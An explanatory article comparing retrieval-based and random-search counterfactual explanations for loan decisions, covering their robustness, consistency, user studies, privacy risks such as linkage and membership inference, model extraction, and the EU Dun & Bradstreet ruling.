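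BetaRCE, proposed by Stępka and colleagues, is the method most relevant to the comparison with random search, because it uses random search throughout. In the benchmark, Growing Spheres finds a first counterfactual, and a second round of Growing Spheres searches outwards from it for a candidate that passes a test on 32 retrained models. The test treats each model's classification as a coin toss with an unknown probability of giving the desired class, and requires 95% confidence that this probability is at least 0.9. With 32 models, a candidate passes only if all of them assign it the desired class.

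On the diabetes and wine data, BetaRCE's counterfactuals were closer and more durable than the nearest neighbour. On HELOC they were slightly further away but much more durable. However, the explainer must be able to retrain the model, which the lender can do but an outsider with a query interface usually can't. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also relies on a panel of plausible models. It trains a generator in advance and lets the user set the minimum average probability of approval across the panel.

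APΔS tests candidate counterfactuals against small random changes to the network's weights. On wine and HELOC, its counterfactuals were closer to the original input than the gradient method's, and more durable than the nearest neighbour's at less than half the distance. On breast cancer data, only 11% of its counterfactuals survived a change of random starting weights, the worst result of any method. A lender can therefore get durable advice without much extra distance if it knows how its model is likely to change, but is safer with a large margin if it doesn't.

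### Different answers for the same person

A random search can give different explanations on different runs, even when the model stays the same. If a search over incomes stops at its first success, two runs for the loan applicant will propose incomes that differ by about £17,000 on average. The average difference falls to £3,700 if each run makes 20 draws and keeps the closest, and to about £80 with 1,000 draws.

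More draws don't always make the advice more stable, however. If the smallest sufficient changes to income and to years of employment are the same size, the search is about equally likely to return either one, no matter how many draws it makes. Two runs would then give different advice about half the time, and an applicant who asked twice could reasonably doubt that the lender's criteria were consistent.

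Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws, makes the runs identical, but it hides the variation without giving a reason to prefer the resulting answer. Stating a rule for breaking ties or showing the applicant both options would be more honest.

Retrieval gives the same answer every time if the file and the model stay the same, but similar people can still get different answers. For example, two applicants might each have two years of employment and a debt of 20, with one earning 47 thousand and the other 47.8. The lender refuses both, with scores of 19.5 and 19.9. The nearest approved person to the first is A, who earns 42 and has five years of employment. The nearest to the second is C, who earns 60 and has two years of employment. The first applicant would conclude that staying in the job matters, and the second that income does.

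Jiang and colleagues describe the usual measure of this problem as the expected distance between the counterfactuals of similar people. One might hope for a guarantee of the form

‖x₁′ − x₂′‖ ≤ k‖x₁ − x₂‖,

so that a small difference between two people could never produce a large difference in advice. According to work they review, methods that return a single counterfactual can't promise this in general. At some point between two people with different nearest neighbours, the answer has to jump. Returning several counterfactuals makes the jump less harmful. Both applicants above would see A and C if the explainer returned two neighbours.

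Staying close to real data seems to reduce the variation. Jiang and colleagues report a theoretical result for linear models, in which plausible counterfactuals vary less when the person's data contain random noise, and a similar experimental finding for another method. They also describe how a developer can train a neural network so that members of one group can always obtain easier recourse than members of another. One suggested defence is to start the search from a random point, which can make this manipulation harder to carry out, although the same randomness annoys the customers of honest lenders.

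New records can change a retrieved explanation too. If the lender has 1,000 approved people on file and adds 100 more from the same population, the chance that one of the newcomers is now nearest to a given applicant is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The new neighbour is at least as close as the old one, so the applicant loses nothing by asking again, but may already have spent months trying to match the old one. If the lender deletes A's record, the next nearest person is further away, although the old advice remains valid as long as the model stays the same.

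Some changes in advice are desirable. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) argues that whether explanations should stay the same after small changes depends on the application. An auditor who wants to know what the model does today needs an explanation that changes with the model, but an applicant who is halfway through following the advice needs it to stay the same.

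### What people learn from each kind

Whether close or realistic counterfactuals serve people better depends partly on how people respond to them, but researchers have often relied on intuition to decide. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and found that only seven had been compared with another method in a user study. They knew of no evidence that people find closer counterfactuals more plausible, or of any study showing which distance formula best matches human judgement.

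Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested this choice in an experiment, reported in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens leaves from five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the mixture. The hidden rule was that growth depended on plant 2, but only if the mixture contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round the players saw which mixtures would have worked better.

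Half the players saw the closest mixture that would have improved the result. The other half saw the closest such mixture in the model's training data, so their condition was very similar to retrieval. Kuhl and colleagues expected the players with real examples to learn more. They recruited 100 people online and analysed 40 in the first group and 34 in the second, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers.

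The "closest" group did better. The difference in pack size grew during the game, and in the last two rounds it was statistically significant and fairly large (0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations). Averaged over the whole game, the difference was not significant. An earlier study with the same game, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), had found that players did better with closest counterfactuals than with no explanation.

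The players' own accounts showed no such advantage. Both groups found the feedback about equally helpful, with average ratings of 3.7 and 3.6. When asked which plants mattered, the "closest" group got 2.9 of five right and the group with real examples got 3.2. That difference could easily be chance, though only the group with real examples did significantly better than guessing. Players may have used the closest counterfactuals as hints for the next round without working out the rule.

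Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes are easier to understand, and that a near miss may motivate people to improve. They also point out that nobody knows beforehand what aliens eat, so players could not tell which mixtures were more realistic.

The training data make this limitation more serious. They were a random sample of at most a third of the possible mixtures, drawn so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The missing mixtures were left out by chance and were as realistic as the rest. Players in the retrieval condition therefore saw more distant counterfactuals that were no more realistic. Real examples might do better in a loan application, where a 22-year-old with 14 years of employment is obviously absurd.

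The number of changes may matter as much as their size. Keane and colleagues describe a series of studies in which people rated explanations with two or three changed features as much better than those with one. This is evidence against minimising the number of changed features, but it doesn't favour whole neighbours either, since they can differ in nearly every feature. Counterfactuals that copy only a few values from a neighbour, such as those NICE returns, come closer to what these participants liked.

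People may also disagree about how much extra effort a more durable explanation is worth. None of the studies in Jiang and colleagues' survey tested robustness on users, but one method it covers lets people choose how much risk to accept that the advice will fail if they don't follow it exactly. An applicant who expects a raise anyway might aim for an income of 56 thousand instead of 48 thousand, while someone who would need a second job to earn the difference might prefer to risk the lower target.

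## What retrieved records disclose

An applicant who receives neighbour A's record learns what A earns and owes, as well as the model's output for such a record. Accounting for this disclosure changes the comparison between the two methods, because a randomly generated record with an income of 48 thousand does not describe any particular person.

### Recognising the neighbour

Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call the problem an "explanation linkage attack" in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*. They divide features into identifiers such as names, which the lender removes; quasi-identifiers such as age, sex and town, which other people can find out; and private attributes such as salary. A recipient who recognises the neighbour from the quasi-identifiers can then see that person's private attributes.

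In *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, Goethals (2024) gives the example of Lisa, whose lender tells her she would have got credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp on file, so Lisa can work out Fiona's salary.

The same can happen in the loan example if the files also record age and town. Suppose A is 38, and the applicant knows a 38-year-old in A's town who started a new job five years ago. Suppose also that the lender has 10,000 customers spread evenly over 50 ages, 20 towns and 20 lengths of employment. There are then twice as many combinations as customers, so A has about a 60% chance of being the only customer with that combination. The applicant then learns that this acquaintance earns 42 thousand and owes 18 thousand.

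The choice of neighbour also discloses facts that aren't in the record. The applicant can infer that A is a customer and that the current model approves A. If the explainer only chooses neighbours that the model classified correctly, as NICE does, the applicant can also infer that A repaid the loan.

### Hiding the neighbour in a group

Goethals and colleagues propose k-anonymity as a remedy, which makes the quasi-identifiers vague enough to fit at least k people on file. Suppose two other approved customers live in A's town: G, aged 36 with three years of employment, and H, aged 41 with six. The explainer can then describe the neighbour as someone aged 36 to 41 with three to six years of employment, an income of 42 and a debt of 18. Three people fit the quasi-identifiers, so k is 3.

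However, the lender would refuse some of the people this description covers. An applicant with three years of employment, an income of 42 and a debt of 18 scores 19.8, which is too low. The other three lengths of employment give a passing score, so 75% of the combinations are valid, a share that Goethals and colleagues call "pureness". The explainer could tell the applicant that at least four years are needed, but that would rule out G and leave two candidates.

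Their algorithm, CF-K, widens the neighbour's quasi-identifiers until k people match them, then adjusts the ranges to preserve detail and pureness. They tested it with k = 10 on six datasets and compared it with anonymising the whole table before retrieving a neighbour. In the table below, "detail lost" is the average share of each quasi-identifier's range or categories that the description covers, counting a single category as zero.

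| Data | People with a unique combination | CF-K: detail lost | CF-K: pureness | Whole table: detail lost | Whole table: pureness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 16.0% | 90.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 7.1% | 69.2% |
| German Credit | 84% | 21.4% | 98.5% | 59.6% | 90.5% |
| Heart disease | 5% | 2.8% | 100% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Hospital costs | 6% | 3.4% | 91.4% | 26.0% | 63.8% |
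| Informs (income) | 76% | 10.0% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 72.4% |

Anonymising only the explanation is better than anonymising the whole table, since most people on file never appear in an explanation. But about one combination in seven on the Informs data would lead to a refusal, whereas an unaltered neighbour is always valid. CF-K took 4 to 32 seconds per explanation on a laptop. In five of the six datasets, explanations lost more detail for members of minority groups, because fewer people share their characteristics.

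*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a less favourable result. Requiring only k = 2 usually protected sensitive attributes better, but it greatly reduced the number of valid counterfactuals. The experiment didn't use CF-K, so the result may differ because CF-K is designed to keep its ranges valid.

Even with k-anonymity, A's income and debt are still exact, so an applicant who can rule out G and H learns as much as before. In Goethals's example, the anonymised description fits three women, but the lender had refused one of them. Anyone who knows about that refusal can exclude her, because the retrieved neighbour must have been approved. Goethals also warns that recipients might combine several explanations, and that a group offers little protection if all its members have similar private attributes.

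### Showing less of the record

An explainer can avoid much of this disclosure by copying fewer values. When NICE starts from A, it returns an income of 42, five years of employment and the applicant's own debt. The applicant doesn't see A's debt, age or town, and about 500 of the 10,000 customers would have five years of employment. A's income is still in the explanation, but it's much harder to tell whose it is.

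Matching on fixed features weakens this protection. If the applicant knows that the explainer searches only among people of the same age and from the same town, they can infer the neighbour's age and town from their own, even if the explanation shows neither.

Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, counted how many training records exactly matched each counterfactual. For records retrieved with DiCE's KD-tree, the average was between 0.8 and 3.5, depending on the dataset. For NICE, it was almost zero on HELOC, which has 23 features, but 0.8 on Adult and 3.0 on COMPAS. With few features and many categories, a mixture of two people's values can easily match a real person's record. However, a record that matches several people is less revealing than one that matches a single person, which is the principle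 behind k-anonymity.

Moving the whole record back towards the applicant hides less than it seems to. The point where the line to A crosses the decision boundary has an income of 38.4, 4.1 years of employment and a debt of 18.6. If the applicant knows that this is 70% of the way to A, dividing each change by 0.7 gives

- income: 30 + 8.4/0.7 = 42
- years employed: 2 + 2.1/0.7 = 5
- debt: 20 − 1.4/0.7 = 18

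which is A's complete record. Keeping the fraction secret may not help, because an applicant who knows that A has five years of employment can work it out from that feature. Rounding the values makes the result less exact but still gives a good estimate.

Copying first and then searching along the line is much safer when only one feature changes. Starting from C, this method returns the applicant's own record with an income of 48. That number depends only on the applicant and the lender's rule, so it reveals only that some approved customer earns at least 48, not that C earns 60.

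### Leakage from random perturbation

Random perturbation doesn't return anyone's record, but it can still disclose personal data. If the explainer draws each new value from a randomly chosen applicant, each of those values is a real person's data. Drawing values from a range can also disclose personal data if the range's upper limit is the income of the lender's richest customer.

The model itself is another source of leakage. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which for a lender's model could reveal that the person once borrowed money. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, found that the distance from a person to their counterfactual can reveal whether their record was used, because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records the model learns from.

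The methods tested included Growing Spheres, a random search. On HELOC, the better membership test identified 3.7% of the training members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 79% of the people flagged would be members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, that would fall to about 4%. On Adult and a hospital diabetes dataset, the test identified 1.0% and 1.6% of members, which is close to guessing.

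Babaei and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who has released counterfactuals and a small sample from the same population but can't query the model. They measured how often the attacker would rank a member above a non-member, where guessing gives 50%. On COMPAS, the figure was 62% for both retrieved records and NICE, 60% for DiCE's gradient method and 69% for Wachter and colleagues' method. On the three larger datasets, no method exceeded 54%.

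They conclude that more realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable. The HELOC results are consistent with this, with 53% for retrieved records and 49% to 50% for the gradient methods, but the highest figure in the experiment came from a gradient method on COMPAS. The average also understates the harm to the people whose records the explainer retrieves, because releasing a record is a disclosure whether or not a statistical test can identify other members.

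Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee than k-anonymity. It limits how much adding or removing one person can change the probability of any output, to a factor of at most e^ε. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the whole process of producing an explanation meets this condition, the accuracy of any membership test, averaged over members and non-members, is at most

1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2.

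For ε = 0.1 the limit is 55%, and for ε = 1 it is 82%. Plain retrieval can't meet the condition for any ε, because the explainer can't return A's record once it has been deleted. A random search can meet it if the lender trains the model with differential privacy and the search uses no other private data. Training this way usually makes the model less accurate, and the shifted boundary may also require larger changes from applicants.

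### Copying the model

Lenders may also worry that explanations help outsiders copy the model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. In one of the earliest, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), a copy trained using counterfactuals agreed with a model for the Adult data about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Later researchers reconstructed decision trees and random forests exactly from closest counterfactuals.

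Retrieval exposes customers more, but it probably reveals less about the model. A closest counterfactual shows where the model changes its decision, while a neighbour's record can be some distance from that boundary.

Withholding explanations doesn't necessarily protect the model, however. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate each feature's influence on a prediction, help someone copy a model. Their feature rankings gave no consistent advantage over choosing features at random. Other details from LIME did help, but copiers could usually reproduce them from their own data. The study didn't test counterfactuals, which give more direct information about the boundary. Oksuz and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

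### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law requires companies to explain some automated decisions while protecting other people's data. The EU's Court of Justice considered one such decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her credit profile. A complex formula alone would not be enough. For this kind of profiling, the Court said the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. The ruling therefore permits an explanation very like a counterfactual one but doesn't require it.

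If a company believes that the required information contains other people's data or trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person requesting access may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. It also repeated that companies should, where possible, communicate personal data in ways that don't infringe other people's rights.

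The judgment doesn't discuss retrieval, but it gives a lender little reason to send one customer another's record. The statement "With an income of 48 the lender would have approved" describes a variation in the applicant's own data. A lender that can truthfully say this would struggle to argue that the applicant also needs to see A's income and debt.

### Who has records to search

Retrieval needs stored records, so a lender can normally use it, but an applicant or outside auditor normally can't and would have to rely on random search. It is easiest for the lender's staff, who may already have permission to see the records when they check a model or review a decision. Goethals considers the privacy risk highest when explanations go to people outside the organisation.

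*Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) considers the opposite privacy problem, in which an applicant wants to retrieve the nearest accepted record from an institution's database without revealing their own details. Applicants could retrieve records this way only if the institution agreed to run the service.

An auditor could instead label public records with the lender's model and retrieve neighbours from them, but records with the right columns are hard to find. A labour survey, for example, might contain income and years of employment but no debts. The auditor could fill in the applicant's own debt. This would keep a realistic combination of income and employment, but the debt might not fit that combination. An old or foreign survey could also make ordinary applicants look unusual.

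Synthetic data, which a generator produces to resemble real records, can include every column the model needs. But someone with the private data has to train the generator, and Babaei and colleagues point out that it can overfit and produce records too close to those of real people. Differentially private generators limit this risk, but the noise they add can blur the rare combinations of features for which an applicant most needs a good match.

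An auditor who gets synthetic data from the lender also has to trust the lender's choice of records. The auditor can confirm by querying the model that each neighbour is valid, but not that the file represents the lender's customers. If the lender left out approved people with modest incomes, applicants would seem to need larger raises than they do, as with the files from a wealthy district.
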